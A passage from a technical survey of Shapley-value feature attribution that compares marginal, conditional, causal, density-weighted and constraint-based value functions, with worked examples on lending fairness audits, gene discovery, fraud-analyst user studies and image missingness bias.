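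Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They generated 1,000 random linear models with three normally distributed features, and did the same with ten, setting some coefficients to zero. They also fitted linear models to randomly chosen columns of a dataset of smartphone movement readings. In each case they took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient, and marginal draws came closer to it than conditional draws. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal method had to match it apart from sampling error, and the experiments only measure how much the two methods differ.

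### Testing both views on a proxy

Frye and colleagues reply that conditional values describe how a model depends on the information in a feature, not how its formula uses the feature. They add that marginal draws are a poor way to study the formula because a complex model's behavior on spliced inputs is uncontrolled.

A model that uses a proxy for a protected attribute is a good test of both positions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from certain districts. Half the applicants live in these districts and half belong to an ethnic minority, and 90% of minority applicants live in the refused districts, compared with 10% of the others. A second lender refuses people directly because of their ethnic group. For a minority applicant from a refused district, the credits for the refusal are:

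| Lender's rule | Marginal credit for district, group | Conditional credit for district, group |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse by district | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Refuse by group | 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |

The marginal values identify which column each lender uses. But an auditor who took the first lender's zero as evidence of equal treatment would miss that it refuses 90% of minority applicants and 10% of the others. The conditional values reflect this disparity, but they barely distinguish the two lenders, which discrimination law may treat differently.

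Conditional credit for a protected attribute doesn't prove unfairness. If a model used only income, and income differed between groups, the protected attribute would still get credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* addresses this by letting the analyst declare some features to be acceptable reasons for a decision and add them first. The paper tests the idea on two synthetic college admissions datasets, using networks whose inputs are gender, department and test score. In the first, the college admits 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women more often apply to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefit from referrals that the data do not record, and the rates are 64% and 36%. When department is always added before gender, gender gets almost no credit in the first case and positive credit in the second.

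Marginal draws would probably pass this test too. A well-trained network would not need gender in the first dataset, and in the second it would use gender in place of the missing referrals. The methods would give different results for a network that used a proxy for gender instead.

Conditional draws can give credit even to a column that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input. It got no credit with marginal draws, but it got some when they included it in the conditional calculation, and the other features then got relatively less. This could help an auditor check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature that the developers left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation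 analysis can also find proxies.

### The same model, two audits

If unused columns can get credit, the explanation depends on which columns the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives the effect of adding a duplicate feature. Suppose the model is $f = A \times B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent binary features that each equal 1 half the time, and both equal 1 in the explained input. The coalition values are 0.25 with neither feature known, 0.5 with one known and 1 with both known, so each feature gets a credit of 0.375.

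Now add a column $C$ that always equals $B$. With conditional draws, $B$ adds something only if it joins before $C$, so

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - 0.5) = 0.167,$$

and $A$ gets 0.417. The model and its output are unchanged, but the credit for $B$ has fallen by more than half, and even $B$ and $C$ together get only 0.333. If $B$ is a protected attribute and $C$ an innocent-looking duplicate, two auditors can report quite different numbers for the same model.

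Marginal draws avoid this problem because an extra column that the model doesn't use gets zero credit and doesn't change the credit given to other features. However, they require running the model on inputs unlike its training data, which the paper regards as inherently misleading. It calls the choice between conditional and marginal draws a "catch-22" and advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

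That conclusion seems too strong, but the example shows that conditional credits from different audits are comparable only if the auditors used the same columns. Some later value functions are designed to avoid the dilemma by limiting marginal draws to realistic inputs.

### Choosing by purpose

In response to this critique, Chen and colleagues argue that both value functions are meaningful and that the choice depends on whether the user wants an explanation that is "true to the model" or "true to the data". They illustrate each purpose with an experiment.

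The first uses records from LendingClub, a website where individuals lend to one another. A logistic regression predicted whether each borrower would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

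This test could hardly have favored conditional values. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting feature $i$ to its average lowers them by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. No ranking can therefore lower the log odds faster than the ranking by marginal values. The test is also realistic only if people can change one feature without changing the others. An applicant who earns more may also borrow less, and applicants can't change their age.

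The second experiment concerns scientific discovery. The researchers took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using conditional values and once using marginal values. Up to each position, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

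A Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. If it picks a non-causal gene, the causal gene gets a coefficient of zero and no credit under marginal draws. Conditional draws share credit across the group.

A different model can also share the credit. Suppose two genes have identical activity and their coefficients must add up to 2. The Lasso penalty is 2 whether the coefficients are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. Elastic net regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which sum to 4 for the first split and 2 for the second, so it divides the coefficient equally. When the researchers fitted an elastic net, marginal values recovered more causal genes than they had with the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values on the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

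The gene test is better evidence than the loan test because its answer doesn't depend on either value function. But its result partly corrects for the Lasso's tendency to drop correlated genes, and biologists often already prefer elastic nets for this kind of work.

Anyone reporting attributions therefore has to state which value function $v$ they used, especially when a feature scores zero. *Null importance* (2026) states formally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of $v$.

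### Value functions that use a causal graph

Neither marginal nor conditional draws show what happens to a prediction when something changes in the real world. If a pay rise lets the applicant pay off debts, marginal draws leave out the effect on debt. Conditional draws include it, but they also shift towards older ages because people with higher incomes tend to be older, even though the pay rise does not change the applicant's age.

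Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. The notation is the same as in the argument about the bank's form, but here the intervention changes the applicant's actual income instead of the entry in the income field. Working out its effects requires a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each absent feature is then a draw from its distribution given its direct causes:

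$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} P\bigl(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j\bigr).$$

Suppose age affects income, and both affect debt. If only income is known, a causal draw takes the age of a random person, then the debt of someone with that age and the applicant's income.

The credit for an unused feature now depends on why it is related to the feature the model uses. The next table shows the credit for $x_1$ when the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which doesn't use $x_1$. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the explained input, and the average of $x_2$ among cases with a given $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$. Asymmetric values, which add causes before their effects, use conditional draws here.

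| Relationship | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Causal values give $x_1$ credit only when changing it would change $x_2$. Heskes and colleagues split each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from putting the feature's value into the model while the other absent features keep their distribution, and the indirect effect comes from the resulting shift in that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects. All the credit for an unused feature is indirect, so the objection to conditional draws depends on whether an explanation should include indirect effects, and if so which ones.

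The paper illustrates the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values divided the credit between season and temperature. The paper argues that people naturally explain events this way, but it did not test the explanations on users.

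Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can change with the order the analyst declares, even when neither feature affects the other. Suppose a model computes whether exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, the asymmetric values become 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, while the causal values stay at 1/4.

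Causal draws also bring back some of the spliced inputs that conditional draws were meant to eliminate. When a hidden factor links two features, the causal value function draws the absent one without using their correlation. The same happens when the coalition contains only an effect of the absent feature. If it contains only a debt of $310,000, the age comes from a random person, so the model may be evaluated on an 18-year-old with that debt.

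This is a problem for the claim in *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that its causal draws prevent impossible data points. The method also draws any feature without causes from that feature's overall distribution. Its main attraction is that the analyst doesn't have to supply a graph. The method learns one from data, using statistical tests to find the arrows and regressions to estimate their strength.

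More seriously, they multiply each feature's credit by its estimated causal effect on the real outcome. A feature with no causal path to that outcome gets zero credit, however heavily the model uses it. For example, if ethnic group has no effect on default, it would get zero credit even in a model that directly penalized minority applicants. This is the reverse of the original objection, and it is worse for an auditor because the method hides a feature the model uses.

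### When conditioning reverses the sign

Causal knowledge also matters for scientific discovery, where Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that conditional credit can suggest a false effect. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

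where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes.

A patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast has a glucose level of 140. The probability of diabetes is 15% whether nothing is known or only the breakfast is known. It is 61% given only the glucose level, but 2% given both, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 - 0.61) \approx -0.30$.

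This is correct as a statement about prediction, since knowing about the breakfast should make the doctor less worried. But a researcher looking for causes might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two unrelated causes become correlated once their common effect is known. It could not occur between the genes and the outcome in the gene experiment, because the simulated drug response was always an effect of the genes. But real disease data may include genes whose activity results from the disease.

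Martin and Haufe propose observing the feature of interest but intervening on the rest of the coalition. Setting a patient's glucose to 140 gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast negative credit in this example because they explain the model, which uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading, whereas Martin and Haufe explain the outcome itself.

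They also tried the method on measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, predicting the level of one from the others. Higher levels of the protein PKC go with slightly higher levels of the target, but the ordinary conditional values for PKC were mixed or negative. The new values kept the positive association.

The new method does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. In the breakfast example, glucose gets +0.17 and breakfast gets 0, but the probability of diabetes fell by 0.13. The method also requires a causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of feature and coalition, so for now it suits small scientific problems better than a bank's model.

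### What analysts do with the explanations

The 2020 critique also raised doubts about whether Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study of 37 reviewers, five of them professional fraud analysts. The reviewers made 3,735 judgments on five datasets, including real card payments. Each saw cases with eight kinds of Shapley value and cases with no explanation, in random order and without knowing which kind was shown.

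The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Reviewers decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers then estimated the effect of each kind of explanation, adjusting for dataset, case difficulty and reviewer experience.

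The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight kinds. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from showing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| Replacement values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, from a single row | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
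| Feature averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

Conditional draws raised confidence the most, but none of the effects on accuracy was statistically significant. If reviewers felt strongly confident in half the cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. Separate marginal draws gave the clearest explanations, although they break more of the relationships between features than single-row draws do.

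The accuracy results are not precise enough to rule out a moderate effect, as the 95% interval for conditional draws runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. The explanations were also approximate. To produce them quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate each kind of Shapley value, and compared the results with slower, more exact calculations. The networks were least accurate for the two kinds of explanation that raised reviewers' confidence most. They identified the most important feature correctly 63% of the time for conditional draws and 53% of the time for replacement values chosen to change the model's decision, which raised confidence almost as much as conditional draws did. The figure for single-row marginal draws was 80%.

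## Value functions that limit marginal draws to realistic inputs

Several researchers have tried to combine the realistic inputs of conditional draws with the zero credit that marginal draws give to features the model doesn't use. They create spliced inputs, as marginal methods do, and then discount or discard the unrealistic ones.

### Weighting the output by the data density

Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output for each spliced input by the density of real data at that point. With a fixed baseline $x'$, the value function is

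$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The resulting attributions are called Joint Baseline Shapley values. If a splice produces a 24-year-old with a $310,000 debt, $p$ is close to zero for that input, so the model's output for it hardly counts. A random version averages the product of the model's output and $p$ over many baselines.

The Joint Baseline value function meets the robustness condition that conditional draws fail. Each coalition value is an output times a density, so if the difference between two models' outputs, multiplied by the density, never exceeds $\epsilon$, their coalition values differ by at most $\epsilon$. In the census test, altering a network more than halved the credit for sex under conditional draws but reduced it only slightly under Joint Baseline.

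The formula also follows from seven axioms, which restrict $v$ itself instead of the way to divide it:

- **Linearity:** a weighted sum of two models has the same weighted sum of their coalition values, and so does a weighted sum of two densities.
- **Symmetry:** two features add the same amount to a coalition if they have identical roles in the model, the density, the explained input and the baseline.
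- **Dummy:** a feature adds nothing if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
- **Null:** with no features known, $v$ depends only on the output and the density at the baseline.
- **Efficiency:** the total to divide is $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.
- **Set relevance:** $v(S)$ depends only on how the model and the density behave when the features in $S$ have their observed values.
- **Robustness:** the condition above holds for some fixed multiple of $\epsilon$.

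The uniqueness proof starts by replacing the model and the density with versions that always use the observed values for the features in $S$. By set relevance, this leaves $v(S)$ unchanged. The features in $S$ now make no difference, so by the dummy axiom $v(S)$ equals $v(\emptyset)$ for the new versions. By the null axiom, that value depends only on the new output and density at the baseline, which are the original output and density at one spliced input. Linearity makes the value proportional to the product of this output and density, and efficiency sets the constant of proportionality to 1.

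The proof never uses robustness. The density enters through linearity, which requires $v$ to double when $p$ doubles. An appendix gives a weaker version of linearity, in which the weights on the densities add up to 1, and an ordinary fixed baseline satisfies it. Under this version, only efficiency and robustness rule out the ordinary baseline, and the efficiency axiom already contains the product $fp$. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for explaining $fp$.

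To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier on equal numbers of real and artificial records. They make each artificial record by putting baseline values into a random set of a real record's entries. Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $q(x)$ the density of artificial records. A perfect classifier gives

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(x) = q(x)\,\frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

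The method treats $q$ as a constant and leaves it out, because only relative densities matter. A record with $c = 0.9$ then gets a weight of 9, and one with $c = 0.1$ gets a weight of 1/9. Treating $q$ as constant is only an approximation. When the random set includes every entry, every row becomes the same artificial record, the baseline. That record is much more common than the others, so the method underestimates its density.

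The classifier is cheap to train. On photographs from 50 categories, it took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate model.

### Credit for the density instead of the model

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* objects that Joint Baseline Shapley explains $f$ times $p$ instead of $f$. In its example, two independent features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, which uses only $x_1$. The product is

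$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x_2^2/2},$$

so $x_1$ cancels out. For the input $(2, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Output $f$ | Density $p$ | $v = fp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| $x_1$ | 7.39 | 0.022 | 0.159 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Both | 7.39 | 0.013 | 0.097 |

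The only feature the model uses gets an attribution of 0, and the unused feature gets −0.063. With an ordinary fixed baseline, the used feature gets 6.39 and the unused one gets 0.

The paper tests the random version on 500 points and compares it with marginal Shapley values. In theory, those values don't exist because the average of $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ over a normal distribution is infinite. The criticism still holds because the fixed-baseline calculation avoids this problem.

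The fault also appears with less contrived functions. If the bank's model gave every applicant a 10% risk, it would use no features, but the Joint Baseline attributions would still add up to $0.1\,[p(x) - p(x')]$. This sum is zero only if the explained applicant and the baseline are equally common.

Unusual inputs are affected most. In the earlier example from Yeh and colleagues, the model is $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the input is $(3, -3, 10)$. With the true density and a baseline of zero, every coalition that includes $x_3$ has a value of practically zero. The three Shapley values are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : −2, so $x_3$, which the model ignores, gets the attribution with the largest magnitude. Yeh and colleagues report that their method does well on this example, but they count any score at or below zero for $x_3$ as ideal.

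Their experiment on photographs shows the same difference between $f$ and $fp$. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under each function's curve, where a smaller area means the function's value fell faster. For $fp$, the area was 0.207 with Joint Baseline Shapley and 0.27 with an ordinary baseline. For $f$ alone, the ordinary baseline did better, with 0.504 against 0.549 for Joint Baseline Shapley.

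### Discarding unrealistic inputs

ManifoldShap, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes instead, keeps the model's output as it is and drops the spliced inputs that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$. When the absent values are marginal draws, its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\, g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]}$$

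where $g$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. In practice a classifier estimates $g$. With only the loan applicant's age known, the software creates 100 spliced applicants as before. If the classifier rejects 30 of them as unrealistic, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ is the average output for the other 70.

The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output inside the region. The paper also proves that this distribution is as close to ordinary marginal draws as any distribution with no weight outside $\mathcal{Z}$ can be.

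The analyst has to choose the region. One option is to use a classifier that separates real rows from rows with randomly perturbed entries, which Slack and colleagues used to hide a model's bias. Another is to include every point whose density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Because densities vary enormously between datasets, the paper chooses $\epsilon$ so that the region contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%.

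Finding that region requires a density estimate. Kernel density estimation, which averages small bumps centered on the data points, works for a few features but needs far more data as their number grows. By the paper's formula, halving its mean squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with 2 features and about 11,600 times as much with 50. A variational autoencoder works better with many features, but it gives a lower bound on the density, so the region tends to be too small.

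ManifoldShap tolerates a poor density estimate because it depends only on whether the density exceeds the threshold. The paper tested this with 50 correlated features and a model that depended on the first feature for 99.9% of the data. ManifoldShap ranked that feature first in 79% to 81% of cases, whether the density came from a briefly trained autoencoder or from the exact formula. Random-baseline Joint Baseline Shapley ranked it first in 10% to 18%.

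### Guarantees and tests against altered models

If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their ManifoldShap coalition values differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside it. When $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region where the density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the values also satisfy the condition from Yeh and colleagues. If the models' difference times the density is at most $\delta$ everywhere, their difference inside $\mathcal{Z}$ is at most $\delta/\epsilon$. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but discards more draws.

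Joint Baseline Shapley lacks the region-based guarantee, because a large enough alteration to the model outside the region can offset the low density there. This matters less for a model that outputs probabilities, because its output can change by at most 1. Altering such a model where the density is below $\epsilon$ therefore changes a Joint Baseline coalition value by at most $\epsilon$.

The main simulation has two normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and the model $f(x) = x_1$. An altered version adds $5x_2$, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The table gives the share of 500 points for which each method ranked the unused feature $x_2$ above $x_1$:

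| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional draws | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, random baseline | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |

The figure for conditional draws isn't an estimation error. The exact formula for two normal features gives 32%.

A second test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and crime data on US communities. The models depended only on race for realistic inputs, but used two made-up columns correlated with race for unrealistic ones. With marginal draws, conditional draws and Joint Baseline Shapley, a made-up column ranked first more often than race did. With ManifoldShap, race ranked first in most cases, and the made-up columns got no credit.

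These results are a best case for ManifoldShap, because the researchers altered each model outside the same region that the method then used. A real auditor wouldn't know where the owner had drawn that region's boundary.

The zero credit for the made-up columns is also less reassuring than it looks, because the classifier apparently accepted impossible records. In the Florida data, a made-up column equals 1 only for African American defendants, so a white defendant with a 1 in that column is impossible. If the region had excluded such records, the column would have received credit, since a 1 would reveal the defendant's race.

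### A compromise that depends on the correlation

ManifoldShap guarantees zero credit for an unused feature only if the region of realistic inputs is a box, meaning that the range allowed for each feature doesn't depend on the others. When features are dependent, the realistic range of one changes with the values of others, so the region is not a box and the guarantee is lost.

A simple calculation shows how much credit leaks to the unused feature. Take two normal features with mean 0 and variance 1, the model $f(x) = x_1$ and the input $(1, 1)$. Let the region be the band around the diagonal that holds 99.7% of real points. At a correlation of 0.9, the band requires $x_1$ and $x_2$ to differ by less than 1.34. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, ManifoldShap accepts draws of $x_1$ between −0.34 and 2.34. Their average is 0.56, compared with 0 for all marginal draws and 0.9 for conditional draws.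 The credit for $x_2$ is half of that average:

| Correlation | Marginal draws | ManifoldShap | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.495 |

At moderate correlations, ManifoldShap discards the most extreme splices and gives the unused feature very little credit, as intended. At a correlation of 0.99, it is almost the same as conditional sampling, and the paper's simulation also showed this.

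The region's size also affects the credit each feature gets. In another simulation, $x_2$ followed a narrow band around the sine of $x_1$, and the model again used only $x_1$. The credit for $x_2$ spread further from zero as the region shrank. Once the region held only 80% of the data, the credit no longer centered on zero.

Strong dependence between features also wastes computation, because the classifier rejects most of the draws. A random draw of a continuous value almost never satisfies an exact constraint, such as the one between height, weight and body mass index. The region then has to include some values that slightly violate the constraint, so that there are draws to average.

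### Two equal features

The hardest case is the example Janzing and colleagues used to argue against conditional draws. It has two binary features that are always equal, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The realistic region contains only $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, each with probability 0.5. For Joint Baseline Shapley, the baseline here is $(0, 0)$.

| Known features | Marginal draws | ManifoldShap | Joint Baseline Shapley |
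|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | $f(0,0)\,p(0,0) = 0 \times 0.5 = 0$ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | $f(1,0)\,p(1,0) = 1 \times 0 = 0$ |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | $f(0,1)\,p(0,1) = 0 \times 0 = 0$ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | $f(1,1)\,p(1,1) = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ |

When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, half the marginal draws give $(0, 1)$ and half give $(1, 1)$. ManifoldShap rejects $(0, 1)$ as impossible, so the average output is 1. All four coalition values then match those from conditional draws, so feature 1 and the unused feature again get 1/4 each.

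With Joint Baseline Shapley, each feature contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so each gets 1/4. The random version, with baselines drawn from the data, gives each 1/8. An ordinary fixed baseline would give 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

A better region or density estimate wouldn't help, because both are already exact here. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ have the same output for every input that can occur, so a method that ignores all other inputs must give both models the same attributions. If unused features always got zero, $x_2$ would get zero because the first model doesn't use it, and $x_1$ would get zero because the second doesn't. The attributions would then add up to zero instead of the required total.

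Under perfect dependence, a method therefore can't ignore impossible inputs, give unused features zero credit and divide up the whole output at the same time. Marginal draws use impossible inputs, while conditional draws, ManifoldShap and Joint Baseline Shapley can give credit to unused features. When dependence is weaker, some splices that separate the two features are realistic, so the conflict is less severe.

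### Replacements that follow known relations

A different approach enforces only the relations known to hold exactly. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) applies it to tables that analysts have assembled from databases, in which some columns often determine others. In the paper's loan example, the column for an applicant's age determines the column for life stage (young, middle or older). Database researchers call this a functional dependency.

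The software collects these relations from the database's declared rules, from the query that built the table, and from the data. It searches the data for cases where one or two columns always determine another, and for rules such as "exactly one of these three gender columns equals 1". The analyst then reviews the list and chooses which relations to enforce.

To compute a coalition value, RelShap first fills in every feature that the known features determine, then uses marginal draws for the rest. For example, if age is known to be 35, it sets life stage to "middle". For one rejected applicant, marginal draws alone made life stage the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap gave life stage an attribution of zero and ranked age first.

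Coalitions that expand to the same set of features share one calculation. If there are four features and age determines life stage, this reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate from 16 to 12 without changing the Shapley values.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model with two inputs, age and life stage. The model's output depended only on whether an applicant's age was above 50, except that it added an arbitrary amount, which depended on life stage, when the combination of inputs was impossible. The rule about age and life stage failed in 31.8% of coalitions with marginal draws, 4.8% with estimated conditional draws, 5.1% with ManifoldShap and none with RelShap. RelShap ranked age first however large the arbitrary amount was, while each of the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first.

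As with ManifoldShap, the test favors the method, because the researchers altered the model exactly where RelShap never evaluates it. Exact conditional draws would also have produced no violations, so the 4.8% comes from estimation error.

On nine further datasets, marginal draws broke a functional dependency in about 5% to nearly 100% of coalitions, depending on the dataset. Enforcing these dependencies often changed the three top-ranked features. The average Jaccard distance between the old and new top three was 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 that results from replacing one of the three features. Nobody knows the right ranking for these data, and the researchers did not test whether people find the new explanations more useful.

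The paper is also inconsistent about how to draw the other feature when only the determined feature is known. Its definition allows only replacements that satisfy the rule, so a known life stage of "older" would restrict the draws of age. But a worked example in the appendix draws the other feature from the whole dataset, which brings back impossible pairs. In that example, $x_1$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. For the model $f = x_1$ and the input $(8, 4)$, the appendix's procedure gives 3.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while the definition gives 2 and 1.5, so $x_2$ again gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

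With the two equal binary features, the value of either one determines the other, so RelShap gives each feature 1/4, the same as conditional draws do.

Lee and colleagues warn that small datasets can also produce false dependencies, which they rely on the analyst to remove. If every applicant has a different income, for example, income appears to determine age, debt and everything else. Knowing the income then completes the whole record, which is the same failure as exact matching. An optional setting that traces rows back to the original database can have a similar effect. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so knowing the age also fixes the job status and the total of past transactions.

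RelShap doesn't address ordinary correlation. A 24-year-old with a $140,000 income and $310,000 in debt breaks no exact rule, so RelShap would accept that spliced applicant, just as marginal sampling does.

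## Images, motion and text

In a photograph, a recording of movement or a sentence, a feature's surroundings usually reveal most of its value. Neighboring pixels usually have nearly the same color, an elbow is always a forearm's length from the wrist, and the words around a gap often leave only a few candidates for the missing word. Marginal sampling ignores these dependencies, so almost every spliced input is unrealistic. Exact rules like those in RelShap are little help, because no formula gives the color of one pixel from the others.

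### Handwritten digits

Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional draws on a version of MNIST in which every pixel is either black or white. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so each explanation consists of 784 Shapley values. A marginal draw might put part of a 3 inside part of a 7, so the network has to classify a jumble of broken strokes.

For any one digit, the attributions from conditional and marginal draws add up to the same total. Conditional draws concentrated the attribution on the handwritten strokes and on a few blank areas where a stroke would have made a different digit, while marginal draws spread it more faintly over the whole area of the digit.

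Frye and colleagues also plotted a pixel's average contribution against the size of the coalition it joins. A Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so this curve shows how quickly the output moves from its average to its final value as pixels appear in random order. With marginal draws, nearly all the change came from very large coalitions, because the network could recognize the digit only when few pixels were left to splice in from other images. Far fewer known pixels were enough with conditional draws, since a few strokes often rule out most digits.

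A concentrated explanation is easier to read but not necessarily more correct, and nobody knows the right attribution for each pixel. The lower errors for MNIST reported earlier don't show which explanation is more correct, because they measure how close an estimate comes to the conditional average, and the use of that average is itself in dispute.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative network to fill hidden regions of a photograph with content that matched the rest. They then searched for the smallest region that preserved the classifier's prediction when the network repainted everything else. On 1,971 photographs, this method marked less area outside the box around the object than methods that filled hidden regions with blur, noise or the average color.

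### Missingness bias

Many explanation methods still black out part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how this affects a ResNet, a standard image classifier that slides small filters across the picture. When they blacked out random square patches of ordinary photographs, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with black squares somewhat resembles. This systematic shift is called missingness bias.

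The bias also makes explanations less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colors, and the resulting lists of important regions were hardly more similar to one another than random lists would be. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones.

They addressed this by using a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a set of patches and can run with some left out. It usually kept its original prediction when large parts of the picture were missing. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half the patches blacked out also reduced the problem, but retraining changes the model being explained.

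In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the model's outputs instead of its inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without blanked features:

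$$\text{bias}(f) = \text{KL}\bigl(\text{class frequencies, features blanked} \;\|\; \text{class frequencies, complete inputs}\bigr).$$

If a model labels half the complete scans "tumor" but only 10% of the blanked ones, the bias is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.37$.

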